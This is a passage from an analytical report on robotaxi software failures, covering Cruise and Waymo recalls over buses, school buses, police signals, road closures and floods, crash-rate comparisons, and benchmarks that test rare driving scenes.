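Cruise's software was right to keep tracking the front of the bus after it went out of view. A car that stopped tracking everything it couldn't see would drive into the path of a pedestrian who had stepped behind a van. But the two halves of the bus are joined, so the software should have revised its prediction for the front when the visible half slowed down. Suppose the bus was travelling at 5 metres per second and began braking at 2 metres per second squared. It would stop after 2.5 seconds, having travelled 6.25 metres. A forecast of constant speed would put it 12.5 metres ahead by then, an error longer than a typical car.

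The faulty feature had been in the software since 12 January, about ten weeks before the crash. Cruise updated the 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash and reported that the new software would prevent the same scenario from recurring.

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the taxi moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of recall 26E087 on the motoring site AutoSpies. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the taxi followed an officer's directions and collided after something obstructed the officer.

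An officer's order to stop lasts until the officer withdraws it or traffic control returns to normal, even if a lorry passes. The officer may also have been able to see the vehicle that the taxi could not.

A persistence filter like the one Rosen and colleagues designed lowers its estimate of the probability that an object is present each time a camera frame doesn't show it. But if a lorry blocks the view, the camera won't show the officer whether or not the officer is still there, so the estimate should barely change. Software that counted a blocked view as an empty one would soon treat the officer as gone. Waymo hasn't said whether its software made this mistake.

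The recall covers 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash. The company finished on 6 November. The slower pace may partly reflect a harder problem, since hand signals vary and the software has to know who is authorized to give them. Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how driverless taxis should handle such signals.

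A car can also misinterpret what has just happened to it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard and steered to the right but still hit the pedestrian. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software wrongly classified this as a collision from the side. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after many types of collision, so the taxi moved off again and dragged the pedestrian forward when it should have stayed where it was.

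Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving 2 million miles a week, that would be once every 5 to 50 weeks. The company stopped its driverless service on 26 October and developed an update that would have kept the taxi stationary.

### When giving way meant driving on

Waymo's recall over school buses began with a feature designed to keep its taxis out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If one of these vehicles needs the space where a taxi is standing, the taxi should move.

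According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature had caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a taxi was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the taxi was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The taxi then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop-arm was out.

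Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a taxi slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus had folded in its arm. On the same date, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a taxi in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered round the front of the bus, turned left and drove along the bus's other side. It passed close to children who were getting off.

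The filing gives unusually clear evidence of which part of the software was at fault. The taxis were already yielding to the school buses, so the software had apparently detected the need to yield. The new forecasting method then led it to calculate that the taxis were blocking the buses, and it ranked clearing the way above staying stopped. Either fault alone might have done little harm, because the wrong ranking rarely or never mattered with the old forecasts, and the right ranking would have kept a taxi stopped even if the software calculated that it was blocking the bus.

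The new forecasts may have been at least as accurate as the old ones. A school bus is about to leave once the children are clear, and better software might detect this sooner. But the law requires other drivers to wait until the lights go off, whatever the bus driver intends. If Waymo's engineers had tested the new method only by comparing predicted paths with real ones, they could have seen an improvement and missed its effect on how the taxi drove.

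Waymo's update corrected the ranking, so the software no longer puts the need to clear the way above the duty to remain stopped. In the terms of the rulebooks that Censi and colleagues proposed, Waymo moved the school bus rule above the rule against impeding others. This is better than adjusting the forecast because it should still work when a future forecast is wrong. The update also improved how the taxis behave near school buses in other ways.

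Wrong priorities also cause errors outside encounters with school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists them as one reason taxis entered freeway construction zones.

### Did the remedy work?

Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December. The filing lists no collisions and 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November.

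Local records suggest that the August release can't explain every case. Atlanta's school district reported six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The earliest happened about three months before the release. According to the filing, engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that Waymo's taxis had sometimes passed them before the increase.

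In Austin, the school district counted 19 cases of Waymo taxis passing stopped school buses by late November. According to the district's letter, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), one taxi drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked the company whether it had done so.

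Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of Austin's cases occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. It is unclear whether the updated software was involved in these cases, because the update reached the fleet gradually and some taxis may still have been running the old version.

That explanation doesn't account for the incidents in January 2026. By then, Austin had counted about two dozen cases, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The NTSB's own investigation includes incidents on 12 and 14 January, about two months after every affected taxi had received the update. School Bus Fleet also covers at least one Austin case with a different kind of failure, in which a remote worker gave a taxi the wrong answer about whether the bus's signals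 were active. Correcting the ranking can't help if the software hasn't registered that the signals are on.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents under examination happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency wants to identify what caused these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

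Both statements can be true. If most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026, the first update was inadequate but the changes after it may have worked. The 12 citations in the filing averaged about 1.6 a week. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026 would have produced more than 30. If enforcement stayed about the same, the absence of any citations in that period strongly suggests that the taxis' behaviour improved.

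But citations are an incomplete measure, because a taxi receives one only if a camera or an officer records the violation and the authorities decide to act. The first event in Waymo's filing did not lead to a citation. NHTSA would learn more by counting how often taxis encountered a school bus with its red lights flashing and how often they failed to stay stopped.

The same count would help test Waymo's claim that its November 2025 update made its taxis better than human drivers at this task. Human drivers set a low standard. Austin's school district reported thousands of violations in one school year, and School Bus Fleet notes that officials attribute the vast majority to people. But people drive far more cars in Austin than Waymo does, so the totals don't show which is more likely to pass a given bus. The comparison also leaves out that a company can correct all its taxis with one update,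 which nobody can do for human drivers.

### Which judgement failed?

The cases can be sorted by the judgements that a driver has to make about an obstacle.

| Case | What the car had detected | What the software misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Google and the bus, 2016 | The approaching bus | Intent: whether the bus would yield |
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | The pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact | What the object was, and so where it would go |
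| Cruise and the articulated bus, 2023 | Both sections at first, then only the rear | How the hidden section was moving |
| Cruise and the pedestrian, 2023 | A collision | What kind of collision it was |
| Waymo and the towed pickup, 2023 | Probably the pickup, since Waymo reports no failure to detect it | How the pickup would move |
| Waymo and the school buses, 2025 | The buses, to which the taxis were already yielding | What the buses needed, and which duty came first |
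| Waymo and the officer, 2026 | The officer and the signal to stop | How long the order lasted |

In most of these cases, the car detected the relevant road user in time, but its software then misinterpreted what it had detected. Better cameras might have helped Uber's car recognise the pedestrian, but they wouldn't have helped Google's car predict that the bus would keep going. The later Austin incidents may turn out to be different, since at least one taxi's software was uncertain about a bus's signals.

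The categories also overlap. In the Tempe and school bus cases, a second part of the system could have limited the effects of the first mistake but made them worse instead.

This affects how far a repair is likely to carry over to new situations. Google taught its software that large vehicles yield less often, which helps with buses and lorries but not with a cyclist who doesn't yield. Uber's decision to keep the history of every object should help with anything that moves, including objects the software can't classify. Waymo's new ranking should protect children whenever the taxi recognises the bus's signals, regardless of what it predicts others will do. Repairs to general mechanisms, like Uber's and Waymo's, are probably more useful in rare situations, such as meeting a badly towed truck, because these will not recur in quite the same form.

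## What happens when a vehicle does not grasp that a road is closed?

A car that misjudges a bus or a pedestrian soon gets new evidence because they keep moving, but a closed road provides much less. A fallen tree stays where it is until someone removes it. Often the road is closed only by a sign, a strip of tape or a row of cones with gaps wide enough to drive through. To stay out, the car has to recognize that these objects mean the road is closed.

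### Fallen trees on Clay Street

The closest real case to the felled tree occurred in San Francisco during a storm on 21 March 2023. Boing Boing's *Self driving taxis entangled in power lines and caution tape* (2023) reproduces a resident's account from the news site SFGate. The resident describes two large trees falling along Clay Street, one onto the street near Polk Street and the other onto a city bus line's overhead wires near Jones Street. The fire department then closed Clay Street between the two trees.

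Two driverless Cruise taxis entered a closed road, passing several downed trees and power lines and driving through caution tape, according to the San Francisco Chronicle, as quoted in Slashdot's *Driverless Taxis are Causing More 'Disruptions', San Francisco Officials Complain*. One caught a low-hanging bus wire and dragged it for the rest of the block. The cars stopped only after driving through a second set of tape and some sandwich boards. Cruise staff then had to reverse the entangled car half a block to take the tension off the wire.

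The transit agency had already cut the power, but a firefighter noted in a report that Mission Local obtained that a live wire would have been much more dangerous. According to the firefighter, the car did not recognise that tape and boards had closed the road, did not recognise the heavy wire hanging in its path, and did not register that it had hit the wire.

Fallen trees seem to have caused the least trouble. Cruise told ABC7 News that some of its cars had briefly entered areas with downed trees or power lines, and that some of those cars had been able to continue on their own. A trunk on the ground is large and solid, so a car can steer around it without identifying it. But a person who had just passed a fallen tree in a storm would expect more fallen trees, and perhaps downed wires, ahead. As far as the accounts show, the cars steered around each obstacle separately and did not use it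 to predict hazards on the rest of the street.

Tape is hard for software to recognize as a barrier. It weighs almost nothing, and a car that stopped for any loose plastic would stop for litter. Tape blocks a road because somebody has stretched it across the whole street and tied it at both ends.

Emergency crews had similar problems before the storm. On 9 February 2023, a police officer lit a flare in front of a Waymo car that was approaching the scene of an explosion. The car kept inching toward a fire hose until officers put it into park. At a fire that January, a firefighter smashed a Cruise car's window to stop the car. Mission Local collected about 15 such reports from the fire department. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often the cars behaved properly at emergency scenes.

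### Chains and gates

Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or responded to them. It does not specify whether perception or planning was mostly at fault.

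A chain is hard to detect because it is so thin. Suppose a taut chain is 3 centimetres thick and a car's lidar sends out beams 0.2 degrees apart vertically (both figures are invented). At 50 metres, neighbouring beams are about 17 centimetres apart, so they usually pass above and below the chain. A beam is certain to hit it only within about 9 metres. A car travelling at 25 mph needs roughly that distance to stop, even if it brakes hard at once. A camera may pick out the chain sooner, unless it hangs against a dark background.

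A gate is easier to see, but a car that recognises one still has to decide whether to wait, as it does with the bus and the tree. The gate of a car park may open within seconds, while one across a park road may stay shut until morning.

Waymo fixed the fault with a software release dated 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the whole fleet by 26 December. According to the filing, the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the filing does not include that car's software version. Waymo did not decide to recall the 1,212 affected vehicles until May 2025, when it did so to meet its reporting obligations. A recall can therefore come months after a company has fixed the fault.

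### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek.

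Slowing down is a sensible compromise for many uncertain hazards. If a car can't tell whether the object in its lane is a bag or a brick, driving over it slowly limits the damage. Slowing down helps much less in a flood, because water that is deep and fast enough will carry off a slow car too. If a detour takes 600 seconds and losing an empty car is as bad as 200,000 seconds of delay (both invented numbers), the car should turn back when the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 0.3%. With a passenger on board, the threshold would be far lower.

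The defect affected only higher-speed roads. Waymo doesn't explain why, but stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, so its engineers may have made the software less likely to stop there.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off such roads where and when the risk of flooding was elevated, while it worked on a final remedy. A month later, on 20 May, another empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The company then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Its San Antonio service had been paused since late April.

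The filing describes only limits on where and when the cars could drive, although The Next Web describes the Atlanta case as the failure of a software patch. The case therefore shows that those limits did not cover a flood, but not that Waymo had tried and failed to teach its cars to judge water. The Miami Herald mentions a separate Atlanta ride, documented by a newspaper reporter, in which the taxi repeatedly tried to drive through flooded streets. As on Clay Street, encountering one blocked road seems to have done little to help the software anticipate the next.

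### Closed ramps and closed lanes

Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025. At freeway speed, a car has fewer good options than on a city street. Stopping in a live lane is dangerous, and a car travelling at 65 mph covers about 580 metres while it waits 20 seconds for a remote assistant's answer. The car therefore needs to recognise a closure early enough to change lanes or continue to another ramp.

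The table gives the main events of 2026. Dates up to June come from Waymo's filing for its first recall over freeway construction zones. Later dates come from Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a French translation of a Reuters report, and from *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A taxi in Phoenix drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone |
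| 19 April | Five more taxis in Phoenix do the same |
| 18 May | Seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | Taxis enter closed freeway lanes eight more times |
| 6 November | Waymo tightens the limits on where its taxis drive, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes |
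| 9 November | Three more taxis enter lanes that cones mark as closed |

The Phoenix closures were easier to prepare for because road authorities had planned them. A company that learns of a closure beforehand can mark it on the map, so the car doesn't have to recognise the sign. After these six entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. The Bay Area entries followed within a month.

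The software had to recognise the cones in the Bay Area as a line. If they stood 15 metres apart, a taxi about 5 metres long could pass between two of them without touching either, and software that looked only for free space would treat the gap as passable. A network may detect every cone correctly and still miss the closure if no part of the software groups the cones together.

Waymo blames one or both of two faults: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or it didn't recognise the construction zone. With the first fault, a taxi may detect that the lane is closed and enter it anyway to avoid something else, much as the taxis at school buses drove on to clear the way, whereas a taxi that doesn't recognise the zone has no reason to stay out. Waymo does not say how many of the entries each fault caused.

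A passenger, Elliot Slade, described one such ride in May to CBS News. The taxi sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential area.

The June update addressed both faults by improving the recognition of construction zones and ranking them higher relative to other hazards. It also made a taxi slow down when it detected that it might already be in one, which is useful because the taxi can respond before the detection is certain. Slowing down helps here, unlike in a flood, because it gives workers time to get clear and makes any collision less severe. Waymo also let its remote assistants do more for a taxi that had entered a construction zone.

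Waymo says its return to freeways began on 25 June, nine days after the update began. The public return seems to have come later, since Holt (2026) reported it on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

### The traffic break and California's ban

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be cleared from the road. In such a traffic break, patrol cars slow or stop the vehicles behind them to keep the road ahead empty for the people working there. A Waymo taxi drove past the stopped traffic and tried to get round the patrol cars. Rivers reports that it briefly used the shoulder. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles before it stayed back, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

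Unlike a felled tree, a traffic break leaves the road ahead clear and ends by itself within minutes, so the right response is to wait. The patrol cars are the only barrier, and the software may treat them as slow vehicles with open road beyond them. The best clue was probably that all the other drivers had stopped.

A day earlier, three Waymo taxis had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* attributes these dates to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. On 11 November, the department barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on every freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working. The department had gained the power to impose such targeted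 restrictions only in April.

To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The company then also stopped freeway service in its other markets. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It kept running on surface streets, with more than half a million trips a week.

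Waymo filed a second freeway recall, 26E086, on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles across the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. The Straits Times reports that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, the company was still working on a final remedy and was keeping the taxis off freeways in the meantime.

### What the return of the fault shows

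Thirteen entries over 38 days led to the first freeway recall, and eleven over 40 days led to the second, so entries per day fell by only about 20% after the June update. Both daily rates look high because each period begins and ends with an entry. The change per mile is unknown because Waymo hasn't published how far its taxis drove on freeways in either period. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the company expanded its California service area in August. If freeway driving had tripled between the two periods, for example, entries per mile would have fallen by about 73%.

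The update may therefore have helped a good deal, but it was still inadequate. The taxis kept entering zones where people were working on foot, and there is little room for error in such places.

Wilkins quotes the defect in the second recall as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, with no mention of other hazards taking priority. Waymo may have corrected the ranking in June but not the harder problem of recognition. A new ranking is a single change that applies everywhere, whereas closures vary in their signs, cones, lighting and layout, so a network can learn the May closures well and still not recognise the next ones. Such a short phrase is weak evidence, though, and the sixth-generation system is another possible cause.

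The 6 November limits failed sooner, when three taxis entered closed lanes three days later. Such limits depend on knowing where the closures will be, so they do little when a crew starts early or moves its cones during the night.

Many of the entries also came in groups. Five happened on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area, three near Burlingame and three on 9 November. These four dates account for 18 of the 24 entries in the two recalls, if the Burlingame taxis are among the eight counted up to 6 November. The software may therefore have misread far fewer than 24 closures, since many taxis can enter the same one.

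In April 2024, a Waymo taxi pulled over into a coned-off area near a Highway 101 ramp in San Francisco, and other vehicles followed it in. Six Waymo taxis got stuck there, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The first taxi could not take another route because the only way forward was the freeway, which Waymo then used only with a human driver on board. Some of the vehicles that followed it had human drivers, so the mistake was not unique to software.

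Seeing other vehicles take a road is often good evidence that it is open, as in the Baidu application that copies how nearby drivers get round an obstruction. It is much weaker evidence if those vehicles share the same software. Suppose a taxi estimates a 20% chance that a lane is open, and a driver is three times as likely to enter an open lane as a closed one. If three drivers who judge independently enter the lane, the estimate should rise to 87%. If the three are identical taxis that all reach the same judgement, the second and third add no evidence, and the estimate should rise to 43% at most. Waymo hasn't said whether its taxis follow one another in this way.

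Showing that a repair has worked takes many more closures than finding the fault did. Suppose taxis enter one in every 1,000 closures they meet, and engineers want to know whether an update has cut this to one in 10,000. To be 95% confident, they would need about 30,000 closures without an entry, which would take 300 nights for a fleet that met 100 closures a night. Waymo could not have gathered that evidence on the road in nine days of updates, so it must have relied mainly on simulation and tests before it resumed.

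### The safety record as a whole

Waymo's main reply to its critics is its crash record. Through June 2026, its taxis had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo says they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

The company publishes the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the approximate totals follow from these.

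| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's taxis | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The taxis had an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, while human drivers would have had one about every 260,000 miles. The figures include every crash involving a taxi, regardless of who was at fault.

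The data on human drivers' crashes come from police reports in the same cities. Kristofer Kusano, a researcher at Waymo, explained the method in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). His team kept only crashes involving comparable types of vehicle, on the types of road where Waymo mostly drives, in the areas it serves. The company concentrates on crashes with injuries because people often don't report minor collisions, while Waymo records every scrape. Outsiders can check some of this work using downloadable files, listed in Waymo's release notes (2025), that give each crash's identifier in the federal reports, along with the human benchmark.

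An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, broadly agrees. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers excluded incidents that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, which left 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo's taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

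The average human driver is a fairly easy comparison for Waymo, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But even if a sober and attentive driver had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than that driver's.

Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If the taxis did most of their driving on slower streets, lower speeds may explain part of the difference in injuries.

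The record has little bearing on how a taxi will respond to cones on a freeway at 65 mph, even if it is very good at city junctions. An earlier edition of Waymo's safety page describes its human benchmark as one for surface streets, and the institute's data ended before freeway service began.

### Few crashes and repeated failures

Both sets of evidence can be right because they measure different things. A taxi that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash total. If each of the 24 entries had a one-in-20 chance of causing an injury crash, the expected number of such crashes would be 1.2, less than 1% of the roughly 185 on Waymo's record. The company's figure would still round to 82%.

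The effect would be much larger if those crashes were severe. Waymo's taxis have had only about three crashes with serious injuries in 271 million miles. If every collision with a road worker at freeway speed caused a serious injury, the expected 1.2 additional crashes would raise that total by 40%.

Nobody knows how dangerous it is for a vehicle to enter a closed road. None of the 11 entries in the second recall caused a collision, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a collision risk of up to about 24% per entry. The entries were also grouped, which weakens the evidence further, since three taxis passing through the same quiet closure provide little more information than one.

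Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, makes a related objection in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He is writing about school buses, but his argument also applies to closed roads. If a failure is new, he observes, different software drove the earlier miles, and those miles evidently did not predict it. If the failure was there all along, the company either didn't know or didn't act. He also asks how anyone outside the company can trust it when it says a fault is fixed, after earlier fixes have failed.

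His point about changing software is strong for rare situations but weaker for ordinary driving, where Waymo's crash rate has stayed low through years of updates. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. If an update made the taxis worse at common tasks, such as following traffic, the crash figures would show it fairly soon, but they might not show a decline in handling closed ramps for months.

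Koopman also estimates that Waymo's taxis broke the rules around school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. Neither it nor Waymo's opposite claim includes a count of the stopped buses each group encountered. The data on road closures is also incomplete. People drive into construction zones too, but no one has published a human rate to compare with Waymo's.

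A reader who commented on Koopman's article asked whether some extra danger in rare cases is worth accepting if the cars save many lives overall. It would be if the only alternative were to give up that benefit, but Waymo could stop just the driving where the failures occurred. It took its taxis off freeways in November and kept its surface-street service running, which preserved most of the driving behind its safety record. The change means longer trips for passengers and more danger for anyone who would have been safer in a taxi on the freeway than in a human-driven car.

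### Why the largest fleet has the longest list

Waymo appears in most of these cases partly because it drives so much. Suppose every company's cars entered a closed road once per 5 million miles on average. A company that drove 100 million miles in a year would expect 20 entries. One that drove 2 million would have a 67% chance of none, so having no entries would show almost nothing about its software. In Los Angeles, crashes involving Waymo's taxis tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road.

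Mistakes are also more visible when a car has no driver. If a Tesla running FSD (Supervised) heads for a closed ramp, the person at the wheel can steer away, and the mistake may never reach a regulator. A driverless taxi that makes the same mistake carries on into the closure, where workers and police see it. Other companies' shorter lists may therefore reflect fewer miles or less visible errors as much as better judgement.

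A larger fleet doesn't excuse any of these incidents, and it gives each uncorrected fault more chances to hurt someone. To compare companies fairly, researchers would need to know how often each company's cars entered closed roads and how many closures they encountered. Researchers don't yet have even the mileage for every company, because US companies must report crashes of their automated vehicles but not how far those vehicles drive without a driver. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, which is why the insurance institute could calculate a driverless crash rate for Waymo and for no other company.

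## What do tests of rare driving situations measure, and how do systems score?

Incidents on the road show that a car can misread a closure, but not how often it does. A benchmark tests every system on the same scenes, so researchers can count successes as well as failures. They must decide which scenes are rare, what a good response looks like and how long to let the response run. Those decisions determine whether a high score is evidence that a car can tell a turning bus from a fallen tree.

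Five benchmarks come closest to the problem. Two consist of recordings from real streets. One is Waymo's *WOD-E2E*, and the other is *nuReasoning*, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built from the logs of Motional, another developer of self-driving cars. Bench2Drive uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and puts parked vehicles, roadworks and accidents in the car's way. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) alters CARLA's standard scenes to test how systems cope with unfamiliar versions. The oldest of the five is interPlan, which adds obstacles to simulations based on real traffic. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*

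| Benchmark | Scenes | What makes them rare | Task | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 real clips | Such events make up less than 0.03% of driving | Plan the next 5 seconds | 8.06 out of 10 |
| nuReasoning | 20,000 real clips | Something unusual changed how the car drove | Plan the next 5 seconds | 73.09 out of 100 |
| Bench2Drive | Short simulated routes | Designers put a hazard on the route | Drive the route | 86.8 out of 100 |
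| Fail2Drive | 200 short simulated routes | Half contain changes that standard CARLA lacks | Drive the route | 67.5 out of 100 on the changed routes |
| interPlan | 80 altered simulations of real traffic | Designers added obstacles, pedestrians or lane changes | Drive the route, given exact object positions | 74 out of 100 |

The scales differ, so the scores can't be compared across rows. The Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive figures come from Gerstenecker and colleagues' comparison of trained systems and include only those that drive from cameras or lidar. The Bench2Drive record is probably higher by now. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *SteerVLA* that their system beat earlier ones by 4.77 points overall and by 8.04 points on 11 of the benchmark's rarer kinds of scene.

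### How researchers find rare scenes

Waymo searched its driving logs with automatic rules and a language model. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the search picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then rejected about 70% of those as too ordinary, which left the 0.03%. This figure covers all the rare scenes, including cyclists losing control, flooded roads and emergency vehicles blocking the street, so any single kind, such as a tree across the lane, is far rarer. The rules also relied on Waymo's own detections and forecasts, so the benchmark was less likely to include hazards that its software missed.

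Huang and colleagues started with more than 100,000 half-minute clips and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, rate each from 1 to 10. To score 5 or more, a clip had to show something unusual that made the car brake, wait, change lanes or otherwise drive differently. Human experts reviewed the clips that passed and confirmed 82%. The categories include stalled and double-parked vehicles, branches on the road and roadworks.

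This criterion suits the turning bus and the fallen tree because both change what a driver does, unlike a tree standing beside the road. But it leaves out scenes where the right response is to carry on as normal, so the benchmark can't detect a car that brakes for every cone on the pavement. It probably also leaves out some of the worst mistakes. A clip of a car driving into a coned-off lane without slowing would get a low rating because the car's behaviour didn't change. Most of the remaining clips are only moderately unusual, with about 81% scoring 5 or 6 and 0.4% scoring 9 or 10.

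Hallgarten and colleagues also began by searching existing scenes. They took a standard set from nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on real recordings, and examined the 51 scenes on which a leading planner had scored below 60%. Faults in the simulation explained 20 of the low scores, and eight scenes contained unrealistically dangerous traffic. In 13 more, the planner had failed at something basic, such as moving off from a stop line. None of the remaining ten had a blocked lane, so the researchers built their own scenes by adding cones, parked vehicles and crashed cars to nuPlan recordings. These scenes can test whether a planner copes with a crash site, but not how often it would encounter one.

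### What counts as a good plan

The simplest measure of a plan is its average distance from the path that the recorded driver took. This measure can give a collision a better score than a sensible delay. In an invented example, the recorded driver pulls out round a fallen tree at 5 metres per second. If the planned path has the car wait 2 seconds for an oncoming car and then drive the same route at the same speed, its average error over 5 seconds is 8 metres. If the plan has the car set off on time but pass 1 metre closer to the trunk and hit it, the average error is only about 1 metre. For comparison, the leading system on WOD-E2E has an average error of 2.61 metres.

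Waymo's benchmark therefore uses human ratings. Software generates up to 64 possible paths from the moment when the car has to decide, and trained raters choose three and mark each out of 10. They deduct 2 points for each safety, legal or reaction-time fault, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A system's plan then receives the mark of whichever rated path it matches best, reduced if it strays too far:

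score = mark × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

To calculate d, Waymo divides the distance between the two paths by an allowed limit, both along the road and to the side, and uses the larger result. After 5 seconds, the limits are 7.2 metres along the road and 1.8 metres to the side for a car that started at 25 mph or more, and half that for a car that was almost stationary. Waymo averages the scores at 3 and 5 seconds and raises anything below 4 to 4. The scale therefore runs from 4 to 10, and a score of 8.06 is about two-thirds of the way up.

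This method allows more than one right answer. For the fallen tree, raters could give high marks both to a path that stops and to one that goes around it. Among 19 systems submitted to the benchmark, those with smaller distance errors tended to get better ratings, but only slightly.

Unlike the car, the raters can also see what other road users did next in the recording. If a paused bus pulled away 4 seconds later, they may mark down a path that began to go round it, even though nothing visible at the time showed that the bus would leave.

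Huang and colleagues still give the recorded path a large role. Their planning score is

NPS = N × D × (0.3P + 0.2C + 0.5H)

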